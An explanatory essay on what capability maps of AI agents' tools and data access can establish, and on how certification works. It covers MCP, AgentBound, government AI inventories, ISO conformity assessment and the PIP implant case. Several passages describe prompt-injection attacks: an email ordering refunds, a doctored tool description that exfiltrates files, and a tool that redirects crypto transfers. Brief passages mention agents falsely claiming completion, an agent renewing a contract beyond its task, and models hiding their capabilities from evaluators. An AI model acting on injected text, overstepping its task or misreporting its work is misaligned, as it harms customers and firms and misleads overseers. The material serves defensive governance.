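# Capability maps and certification of AI agents: what an inventory of tools and data access can and cannot establish

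## Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task by choosing and calling tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is a function, program or service that the agent can call to read or change something, for example to search old support cases or make a payment. A capability map, or inventory, lists the tools, data, credentials and destinations open to an agent. If a firm selling a customer-support agent shows a buyer a complete map, what does the buyer learn, and what would a certificate add?

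A full capability map is a claim that the agent can reach the listed tools and data and nothing else. In a certificate, a third party who has seen the evidence attests that the agent meets specified requirements.

Sellers make many claims about agents that a list of tools cannot settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds such claims in procurement answers, system documentation and incident reports. Typical examples are that a person approves every external email and that every action is logged. Zhao also describes a teaching case in which an auditor starts with only the configuration of a document agent. The configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent call an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain. The auditor learns from this that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. But the auditor cannot determine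 whether the emails it sent in March complied with the firm's approval policy, because a configuration contains no record of emails.

### A support agent with six tools

Take the seller's agent to be an invented one with these tools:

| Tool | What a call does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Reads messages in the support mailbox | Reading only |
| `search_cases` | Searches past support cases | Reading only |
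| `query_customers` | Queries the customer database | Reading only |
| `fetch_url` | Fetches the page at a web address | Any address |
| `send_email` | Sends an email from the support mailbox | Any recipient |
| `issue_refund` | Refunds a customer through the payment service | Up to £200 each |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployed agents into nine categories. One is the customer-service agent, which looks up order histories, processes refunds and creates tickets, and is connected to a customer database, a payment gateway and email. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of "agent". The Act regulates AI systems, and the rules that apply depend on where an agent operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. A support agent that handles orders falls under transparency and data-protection duties, but if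 the firm integrates it into credit or insurance decisions, it can become a high-risk system with much heavier obligations. The paper therefore says the provider's first compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, ahead of any question of architecture.

Four of the six tools only read, and two change something outside the agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) similarly distinguishes "perception" tools from "action" tools, with a third group, "reasoning" tools, for analysis. Among 177,436 publicly available agent tools, the share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimates use from download counts, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the percentages are rough, but the increase is clear. Stein also considers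 how much an agent can reach through a tool. `issue_refund` does one thing through one service, whereas `fetch_url` can reach the whole public web. One-line entries in a capability map can make the two look similar in scope.

### From proposed call to executed call

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. Anthropic, another AI developer, defines it similarly and offers "scaffold" as a synonym. But usage is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one practitioner's public question about what people meant by the two words. A buyer who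 finds either term in a supplier's documents should therefore ask which software it covers.

Say a customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked. The harness sends the model the firm's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the six tools. The model outputs a proposed call, which is just structured text containing the name `query_customers` and an order number. The harness parses that text, runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. The order exists and the price matches, so the model proposes `issue_refund` with the amount 38. The harness passes this to the payment service and returns the confirmation to the model as text. The model then proposes a `send_email` call to inform the customer, and the harness runs it. The loop ends when the model proposes no further calls.

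The model never contacted the payment service directly. Every effect went through the harness, so a check in the harness or the payment service can stop a refund that the model has already proposed. An instruction such as "never refund more than the purchase price" can only make the model less likely to propose a refund that breaks the rule. A harness doesn't always include such checks, and OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the systems around it.

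The closing email also deserves some suspicion, because it is the model's account of what happened. The refund itself is an entry in the payment service's books. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Credentials and permissions

For most of these calls the harness needs a credential, a secret such as a key, token or password that proves a program's identity to a service. The support agent needs a database login to run its query and a key from the payment provider to issue its refund. Fetching a public web page needs no credential. Anyone who holds these credentials can act as the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand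 and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

A permission is a right granted directly to the agent, such as the right to call one tool. Authority is wider and includes every effect the agent can bring about, including effects through other programs, agents and people. A working credential does not prove that someone approved whatever the agent does with it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, and the payment would go through. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. A map of this agent would correctly show a payment connection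 with a spending limit, and the renewal would fall within what the map showed.

### The Model Context Protocol

Until recently, a developer who wanted an agent to use a new service usually had to write the connection by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to AI models. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The project's announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads don't measure how many agents use MCP, but most capability maps will clearly have to deal with it.

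The harness requests a list of tools from a server, and the server returns it. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the arguments, and the harness sends the call. The server then runs the tool and returns the result. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that fixes which arguments a call may contain. For `issue_refund`, the format might require an order number and an amount. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's request. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but according to the Model Context Protocol overview, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves that to the people who build on it.

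Whoever runs the server supplies the tool descriptions. Under the standard, developers should therefore treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server. Descriptions also affect what the agent does, because the model uses them to choose tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they advise organisations to standardise the wording. The descriptions most likely to end up in a buyer's map are therefore the supplier's own, which the supplier may have written to get the tool chosen.

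### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text placed in material the agent reads leads it to act on someone else's instructions. This works because, in the loop described above, the firm's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a fetched web page all reach the model as text, and no reliable marker separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems for agents, describes this confusion of instructions and data as unavoidable in agents.

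The attack on the support agent needs no access to the firm's systems. Someone writes to the support address to complain about a late parcel and adds a paragraph, made to look like a note from the firm's refunds team, telling the assistant to refund £200 on a certain order. `read_inbox` delivers the paragraph to the model. If the model follows the instruction, the harness executes a refund that is within the limit, through a listed tool, with a valid credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a comparable case, in which a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and add that a web search can also bring in hostile text.

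As Stein observes, access to the open web makes an agent more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and the agent can act on them only if it has a tool that lets it. An agent whose only tool is `read_inbox` could be fooled by a hostile email, but it could not make a payment.

### The map and the action surface

An agent's action surface is the set of actions it can take in a deployment, whether or not a document such as a capability map lists them. Deleting the `issue_refund` row from the map doesn't stop the agent from issuing refunds. To shrink the action surface, someone has to remove the tool, withdraw the payment key or block the call.

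OpenAI's guide uses a similar term, "reachable surface", for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. Data counts even when the agent changes nothing. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The reviewer can stop a bad email from being sent, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive record and may be able to disclose its contents through another permitted path.

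The map and the surface can easily differ, because an agent may have several ways to reach the same destination. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool combined with the user's login, or a code-running tool combined with an access token. A map with a row for "browser" and no row for "Google Drive" would list the tools accurately but omit the user's files, which would still be on the surface.

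The surface can also grow over time. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action with its next update. If the supplier of `search_cases` adds case editing, and the login behind the tool allows edits, the surface grows immediately, but the map is out of date until somebody revises it. Under MCP, the list of tools a server offers may change, and it may also depend on the credential sent with the request, so two people who query the same server at the same time with different credentials can get different lists, both correct.

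The six agencies describe a hypothetical failure in customer support. An organisation builds an agent that sorts tickets and retrieves account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on approvals it stored earlier, it can call sensitive account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of these elements is unusual. A map that listed this agent's capability as "retrieves account information" would have recorded what its owners intended, but not the account-management functions it could call.

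### Two meanings of "capability"

In "capability map", "capability" means access, or what the agent has been connected to. OpenAI uses the word this way when it advises firms to keep an inventory of approved capabilities and the deployments that may use them. Much of the literature on AI safety instead uses it to mean what a model is skilled enough to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses this second sense when it reviews the evidence on the capabilities of general-purpose AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide uses both senses within a few pages, describing tools that expand an agent's capabilities and models that hide their true capabilities from evaluators.

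A buyer who asks for a "capability assessment" may thus receive either a list of connections or a table of test scores, and neither can replace the other. A mediocre model can issue refunds if it has the payment key, but even a model skilled enough to write the command that wipes the customer database cannot run it through a read-only login. If the seller replaces the support agent's model with a more skilled one, all six rows of the map stay the same, although the new model may find uses for `fetch_url` that the people who approved the tool did not anticipate.

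## What a capability map contains and how it is compiled

A useful capability map has nine fields for each tool. Five cover what a call can do: the tool and its version, its operations, the limits on its arguments, the data it can reach and the destinations it can send to. The other four cover control: the credential the tool uses, whether its actions can be reversed, the approval step and the owner. A row that reads "`send_email`, any recipient" is accurate but of little use to whoever governs the agent, because it omits the credential, whether anyone checks a message before it is sent, and whom to call when one goes wrong.

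A capability map should record each tool's version because suppliers change their tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise firms to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify that list regularly. The map should also record whether each action can be undone and whether it needs approval, because Nannini and colleagues consider the central design decision for an agent to be which actions run on their own, which need a person's confirmation and which nobody can undo.

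For the support agent, the first five fields might look like this:

| Tool and version | Operations | Argument limits | Data reachable | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` 1.4 | Read messages | Support mailbox only | All messages and attachments | None |
| `search_cases` 3.0 | Search past cases | Any search text | Past cases and staff notes | None |
| `query_customers` 2.2 | Look up a customer | One order number or email address | Names, addresses, orders | None |
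| `fetch_url` 1.1 | Fetch a page | Any web address | The public web | Any web server |
| `send_email` 1.4 | Send a message | Any recipient, any text | None | Any email address |
| `issue_refund` 5.1 | Refund an order | One order, up to £200 | Refund confirmations | Payment service |

And the four fields on control:

| Tool | Credential | Reversible? | Approval step | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
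| `read_inbox` | Mailbox login | Changes nothing | None | Support manager |
| `search_cases` | Case-system login | Changes nothing | None | Support manager |
| `query_customers` | Database login | Changes nothing | None | Data team |
| `fetch_url` | None | Nobody can recall a request | None | IT |
| `send_email` | Mailbox login | No | None | Support manager |
| `issue_refund` | Payment key | Only if the customer repays | None | Finance |

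The fuller map shows details that the short list of tools left out. No action needs approval, and `read_inbox` and `send_email` use the same mailbox login. That login would allow sending, so `read_inbox` is "read only" just because of how its supplier built it.

The destinations entry for `fetch_url` matters because a tool for reading web pages can also send text out. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), who present the *AgentBound* security framework for MCP servers, describe an attack in which a doctored tool description contains an instruction to paste a file's contents into a web address on the attacker's site. When the model fetches that address, the attacker receives the file. The "None" entries in the first three rows also slightly understate where data can go, because the harness passes every result to the model. If an outside company hosts the model, that company receives the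 data too.

### Where the entries come from

The easiest place to start is the declared configuration, meaning the harness's settings and the tool lists that MCP servers return. It gives names, versions, stated limits and approval settings within minutes. But it records what somebody intended, which may differ from what the agent can do. Bühler and colleagues point out that many MCP servers run as sub-processes of the agent on the same machine and inherit its privileges. A server that declares one harmless tool may therefore be able to open any file the agent's account can open. Some agents also find and connect to new tools while running. Nannini and colleagues warn that an assessment of such an agent may describe a tool catalogue that is already out of date.

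Source code can settle questions that the configuration leaves open, such as whether the £200 cap is a check that rejects larger refunds or only a sentence in the tool's description. But a buyer often can't get the code of a hosted service, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools may load new packages as they run. A hurried reader can also be misled by the code. Bühler and colleagues reproduce part of a malicious Google Maps server in which a function starts with Google's real address and then assembles a different one from lists of character codes, so a search of the function for web addresses would find only Google's.

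The identity system issues credentials and records what each one may do, which gives an outer limit on an agent's access to any service that checks credentials. A database administrator can list every table the support agent's login can read, regardless of which queries `query_customers` normally runs. This access is often broader than the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The identity system has no information about `fetch_url`, which uses no credential. If three agents share a login, the system records what that login may do but not which agent needs which permissions.

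Network rules fix which addresses a program may contact, whatever its code does. When Bühler and colleagues ran the disguised Maps server in a container that allowed connections only to Google's address, the altered call failed. The rules do not restrict what travels over a permitted connection. In the same tests, a messaging server with an SQL injection flaw, which lets hostile text reach a database as a command, remained open to attack because the rules had to allow the database connection it needed. If the support agent's rules permit the email service, they permit every recipient that service will deliver to.

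Run records list the calls the agent made and their arguments, and they can reveal tools missing from the map. They are weak evidence that an agent lacks a capability, because an agent that has never emailed a competitor may still be able to. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that tools may act outside what the firm monitors. The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents claimed to have completed tasks while the state of the system contradicted them.

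Whoever compiles the map should therefore start with the credential grants and network rules, which limit what can happen, then use configuration and code to explain each entry and records of past runs to look for omissions. Starting with the configuration is quicker, but the resulting map tends to show what the firm intended the agent to be able to do rather than what it can do.

### Why data access is the hardest column

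Somebody can look up the answer for most of the fields, such as whether the payment key exists or whether Finance owns the refund tool. The data column is harder to fill in because a tool's interface specifies the form of a request but often very little about the data behind it.

The input format for `query_customers` requires an order number or an email address. A call might return one order, the customer's full history, or a record that joins both to a credit check from another system, and all three would fit the same input format. The entry "Names, addresses, orders" in the table above comes from the supplier's description. To check it, someone has to list the tables and columns that the database login can read and ask the people who run the database what is in them, because a column called `notes` may hold delivery instructions or details of a customer's illness.

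The data an agent can reach can also change while its tools stay the same. If the data team adds a table of bank details to the database and the login covers new tables by default, the agent gains access to them without any new version of `query_customers`. The firm doesn't control what arrives in the mailbox that `read_inbox` opens, since customers can attach whatever they like, including scans of their passports, so the map can name the mailbox but can't give a stable list of its contents.

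The manifests in *AgentBound*, files that declare what an MCP server needs, show the same difficulty. A manifest's entry for reading files names no directory, and the user supplies one when the server runs. One developer who reviewed a manifest objected that its entry for environment variables, the settings and secrets that an operating system passes to programs, should list the exact variables the server used. Bühler and colleagues agreed, and answered that their system requests those at run time. An auditor therefore can't fill in the data column from the file distributed with a server, and needs to see the permissions granted in a particular deployment.

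### AgentBound's manifest

The manifest is the existing form closest to a capability map that a machine can read and enforce. It holds a short description in English and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary of fewer than twenty, such as deleting files, running system commands, making outgoing connections and using the camera. Bühler and colleagues derived the vocabulary from 16 published uses of agents and from Android's app permissions. A container runs the server and blocks everything that the manifest and the user have not allowed. In tests with malicious servers, the container stopped nine attacks that went outside those limits. It could not stop a time-telling server whose description contained an instruction for the model to route cryptocurrency transfers through another address, because that attack used only permitted connections.

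The choice of permission vocabulary affects what the map shows. Some of the servers control a phone plugged into the computer. With Android's permission list, the generated manifests included phone permissions such as reading text messages, although these servers need permission to run commands on the computer. "Run system commands" is the correct entry, but it covers almost any action.

Few developers will write manifests by hand, so the team had AI models draft them from the code and documentation of 296 popular MCP servers. One model wrote five drafts for each server, and another merged them. About 83% of the manifests listed outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing files.

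The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 of the 96 manifests that the team sent to the servers' developers. The developers did not reply to 74% of the requests. The percentages reported for the rest correspond to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion, and the accuracy figure excludes those under discussion.

In a second check, two of the researchers spent eight hours each writing manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96%, but a typical server needs only a few capabilities, so much of that agreement comes from entries that both versions left blank. Only 28 manifests matched exactly. The other 20 contained 29 differences, 23 of which were capabilities that the generator had left out. The developers who replied had reported no omissions, which suggests that a supplier's quick confirmation is poor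 evidence that a map is complete.

When an AgentBound manifest omits a capability, the container blocks that capability and something stops working, which reveals the omission. The same omission can go unnoticed for years in a map that exists only as a document.

### Bills of materials and registries

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product and their versions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers of agents to American guidance on such lists, and their further reading includes a G7 working group's paper on a version for AI. OWASP, a software-security foundation, has a project for an AI bill of materials, called AIBOM.

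Such a list helps most when someone discovers a flaw in a component and the firm needs to know which of its agents contain it. It fills in the first field of the map but includes little about access. Two firms could install the same support agent, with the same bill of materials, and one could give it a read-only database login while the other gives it an administrator login.

An agent registry lists the agents themselves. The six agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that the registry link this identity to an approved role, and that firms periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison matters because some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. The agencies also advise firms to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. An unlisted agent then fails, which gives somebody a reason to correct the list,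 as with AgentBound's manifest. The agencies recommend a separate registry for tools and other third-party components.

### The AI Agent Index

A buyer without access to a supplier's systems can still compile a map from published material. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that acted with some autonomy, had a large public following or came from a significant developer, and were available as general-purpose products that needed little set-up. Of the 30, 12 were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents for their workflows.

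Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its tools, approval requirements, monitoring and safety tests. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They did not test any agent's behavior. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any form, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

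Of the 1,350 fields, 227 had no information. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. The business platforms, the group closest to the support agent, lacked 66% of their safety information, compared with 44% for chat applications. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no documented guardrails for nine. Support for MCP was much easier to establish, and 20 agents had it. A buyer can therefore learn more from public material about what an agent can connect to than about how anyone has limited or tested it.

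These figures count disclosures, and a developer may have unpublished test results. The Index therefore uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed an absence. Any capability map could use the same convention. In the support agent's map, "None" under approval should mean that someone checked the harness and found no approval step. If they only looked in the manual and didn't find one, the entry should be "None found".

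An outside map of a business platform's agents may also differ greatly from what a given customer has switched on. Staufer and colleagues, for example, recorded the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily configure. In their case study of HubSpot's Breeze agents, they note that the platform can't anticipate every deployment and the customer can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Each can fill in only part of the map, so a buyer who wants a complete one has to combine entries from both.

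### Who asks for inventories

The six cyber agencies want lists for security reasons. Their May 2026 guidance adds a procurement case to the customer-support one. An attacker takes over a minor tool and through it gains an agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. A map with a credential field would have shown beforehand how much an attacker could reach through the tool, provided someone kept the map current. The agencies therefore ask firms to log changes in identities and privileges and to audit them regularly.

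Nannini and colleagues want their inventory for a legal reason: a provider that overlooks an action may overlook a law that the action brings into play. They propose four questions for every tool:

- Does it process personal data?
- Does it interface with a connected product or a related service?
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
- Does it operate in a regulated sector?

For a support agent with customers in the EU, the answer to the first question is `query_customers`, `read_inbox` and `search_cases`, and the payment connection behind `issue_refund` makes the rules on payment services relevant. Nobody can answer the first question from a tool's input format, so the legal analysis depends on the data column, which is the hardest to fill in.

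The affected persons on their list would add a tenth field to the map, and they include people who are not the firm's customers. An email to the support mailbox may describe a neighbour who took in a parcel, or a relative whose card paid for the order. Because agents change after release, the paper recommends versioned snapshots of the tool catalogue, the agent's memory and the policies that bind it. An auditor can use dated snapshots to find out what the agent could reach in March, for example, which is not possible with a map that shows only the current state.

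### How complete official inventories have been

US federal agencies have had to compile inventories of their AI uses since 2020, and auditors have checked the results. These inventories list uses such as detecting fraud in loan applications but do not list individual tools or credentials, so they ought to be easier to compile than a capability map.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, published its main review in December 2023. It covered 23 civilian agencies but not the Department of Defense. Five agencies had given comprehensive information for every use they reported. Another 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, some of which lacked required items such as a system's stage of development. Two inventories listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

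The lists have grown since then. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The same article covers a May 2026 GAO report on the Small Business Administration, which published its first inventory only in March 2026. The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, but its officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had nothing to report, according to *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026). In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

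Officials misjudged what counted as AI, and the people responsible for the list left, both of which can happen even when the systems are technically simple. GAO recommended that the agency define who is responsible for reporting and document how it carries out its procedures. A capability map needs the same two things, which is a good reason to require the owner field and a written rule for what counts as a tool.

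Counts alone don't show whether a list is complete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Defense Department dated October 2026, gives 378 reported uses as of February, a figure from the department's own officials. The Department of Homeland Security seems to have done better at providing required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, a secondary account, reports that GAO found this information in the department's January 2026 inventory. However, the entries for immigration enforcement tools contained little about how well they perform.

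## What certification attests

Even a complete inventory may not show a buyer whether the agent meets a particular requirement. Certification starts from the requirement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard vocabulary for certification as ISO/IEC 17000.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms, so an unstated expectation doesn't count, however reasonable it is. "The agent refunds no more than the customer paid" and "the agent treats customers fairly" both qualify, although the second would be much harder to assess. The object of an assessment is whatever the requirements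 apply to, which can be a product, service, person, organisation, set of data or claim. An assessment can also show that the object does not meet the requirements.

Attestation is the step at which somebody issues a statement on the strength of this work. In the 2004 edition, ISO described it as conveying assurance by issuing a "statement of conformity". Certification is attestation by a third party. (When the object is itself a certifier or a testing laboratory, the word is accreditation.)

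A certificate shows a buyer that an assessor checked an agent for specified things, in a specified way, and was satisfied with the evidence. A certified support agent may still have a fault that the evidence didn't reveal, and the lack of a certificate doesn't mean that an agent makes mistakes with refunds.

### First, second and third parties

The provider of the object carries out first-party activities. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does. ISO also includes consumer groups and regulators that act for users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

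The seller's map of the support agent is a first-party statement. It remains one even if the seller hires a consultancy to write it but controls the work, because ISO's classification depends on who has control. If a large retailer sends its own engineers to examine the agent before buying it, that is a second-party assessment. This may well be the most thorough kind, since the retailer will bear the losses, but the engineers will examine what matters to their employer, and other buyers may never see the result.

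A third-party certifier isn't necessarily thorough. ISO distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be free of its client's control and still depend on the client's fees.

### From selection to surveillance

A scheme is a set of rules that describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method of assessment. ISO's draft guide to such schemes, *Conformity assessment* (2025), starts with selection and determination, followed by review, decision and attestation, and then surveillance. A certifier could apply these stages to the requirement that the support agent never refunds more than the customer paid.

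During selection, the certifier specifies the version of the agent, the deployment and the period she will examine. If the agent made 9,000 refunds in the quarter, she also needs to choose which to check. ISO allows sampling by a fixed procedure, by an automated system or by professional judgement. A random sample of 300 would give a fair picture of ordinary refunds but could easily miss a rare failure, such as paying a customer twice because they wrote from two addresses.

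Determination means finding out what the selected items are like. ISO has several words for this, and suppliers often use them loosely:

- Testing determines a characteristic by following a procedure. The certifier might send the agent staged complaints that claim a £38 kettle cost £150.
- Inspection examines an object and judges whether it conforms, with professional judgement where the requirement is general.
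- An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements that somebody fixed beforehand. Here, the auditor would compare the payment service's entries with the order prices.

Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that no refund in March exceeded the price, but she can at best find it plausible that no future refund will. Buyers mostly care about how an agent will behave, but much of the evidence behind a certificate concerns past events or results.

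According to the glossary entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Evaluation*, the standard for product certifiers uses "evaluation" to mean selection and determination together. A supplier who reports an evaluation of its agent has therefore claimed only the first part of the process, which comes before any certification decision.

In the review, somebody considers whether the work so far was adequate. They might notice that all 300 refunds were for single items, although half the shop's orders contain several. A decision follows the review, and attestation comes only if that decision is favourable.

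Surveillance audits repeat some of this work while the certificate is in force. ISO's (2024) requirements for certifiers of information-security management provide for surveillance, recertification and special audits, and for suspending, withdrawing or reducing the scope of a certificate. Schellman, a certification firm, starts its first surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and requires clients to disclose significant changes in the meantime. This timetable may suit a company's procedures, but it suits the support agent less well because its supplier can replace the model or add a write action to a tool in an afternoon. The client may not realise that the change is significant enough to disclose.

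### Products, management systems and persons

ISO's draft guide has separate annexes for certifying products, management systems and persons. All three kinds of certificate can appear on the same sales page, so a buyer needs to know how they differ.

A product certificate would cover the support agent itself, attesting, for example, that version 3 in a given configuration met the refund requirement. A management-system certificate concerns how an organisation works. It might attest that the seller has procedures for approving new tools and handling incidents, and follows them. A certificate for a person concerns competence, for example that the engineer who connected the payment service has passed an examination.

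A seller with excellent procedures can still ship an agent that overpays refunds, and a well-qualified engineer can misconfigure one. The certificates for the seller's procedures and the engineer's qualifications would still be accurate, because neither covers the agent's refunds. For software that changes quickly, a careful buyer would want a management-system certificate as well as a product certificate. A product certificate for version 3 doesn't cover version 4, but sound procedures for testing changes give the buyer some reason to expect that version 4 will also work.

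### The target of evaluation

Even a certificate for a product may cover much less than the product's name suggests. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, addresses this explicitly. ISO also publishes the standard and released the fifth edition of its first part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May.

An evaluation under the Common Criteria examines a precisely defined "target of evaluation". The standard covers how to define the target, its boundary and the configurations it includes, according to the summary of ISO (2023), the European edition. A document called the Security Target states the security requirements for that target. The evaluators check the product against this document, according to atsec (2024), an evaluation laboratory's introduction for developers, and a separate manual sets out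 the minimum they must do. A product that passes has met the requirements in its own Security Target, and another product of the same kind may have passed against a different one.

The assumptions behind a certification matter as much as its boundary. Common Criteria (2024), a list of corrections to the standard, notes that evaluations typically assume that administrators follow the Security Target's policies at all times, and that some of those policies can concern the product's operating environment. If an administrator ignores these policies, the certificate no longer describes the product as it is being used.

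Two Security Targets for the support agent could differ greatly in scope. The first might cover only the harness and the three tools that read the firm's own records, and require the harness to reject badly formed calls. It would exclude the model, `fetch_url`, `send_email` and the payment service. The second might cover the whole deployment and require that no customer's data reach anyone except that customer. A seller could easily obtain a certificate against the first and then advertise "a certified support agent", although the certificate would cover very little of what worries a buyer. If an administrator later connected a seventh tool, both certificates might remain formally valid, but neither would apply to the agent as deployed.

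A certificate attests only that its object met certain requirements within a certain scope, which includes the version, configuration, period and assumptions. Someone who has seen only the badge doesn't know the object, requirements or scope.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years. It had obtained the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU, for implants filled with medical silicone. A French court convicted the founder and several former managers of fraud, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

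The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes a claim against TÜV Rheinland, a German "notified body", meaning an organisation that EU law authorises to assess products before sale. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008. The French authority discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and she had the implants removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

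PIP's chosen route to the CE mark required the certifier to audit the company's quality system and examine a design dossier describing the product's design, manufacture and performance. The certifier then had to check periodically that PIP was applying the approved system. It could arrive unannounced, ask for tests and demand records, but the court held that it had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the certifier had to take all the steps necessary to meet its duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that the certifier is involved to protect the end users of devices, while national law governs whether they can claim damages from the certifier.

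Much of this is a matter of scope. The assessment mostly covered a quality system and a dossier, while patients could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the silicone. But surveillance was also supposed to establish that PIP was applying its approved system, and PIP was substituting industrial silicone for the approved kind. The assessment therefore failed even within its own scope. A likely reason is that a company can control what inspectors see when it knows they are coming.

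A capability map is the maker's description of a running agent, much as PIP's dossier was the company's description of its implants. An assessor could examine the map with great care without learning what the maker had actually shipped.

The EU has since changed the rules. A European Commission recommendation (2013) gives notified bodies guidelines for product assessments, quality-system assessments and unannounced audits as distinct tasks. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced on-site audits and verify that sampled devices match their technical documentation. The PIP affair heavily influenced this revision, according to Mezher's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017).

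### Online trust seals

A determined fraud can defeat many kinds of check, so the PIP case may be weak evidence about certification in general. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured how certificates performed across a whole market. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals at the time, certified websites, which then displayed its seal on pages where visitors registered or paid. Edelman asked whether the seal gave visitors any reason to trust a site more.

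His test comes from Bayes' rule. Write *s* for "the site has a seal" and *t* for "the site is trustworthy". Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*),

that is, if trustworthy sites get the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. This is equivalent to saying that sites with the seal are trustworthy more often than sites without it, which is easier to measure.

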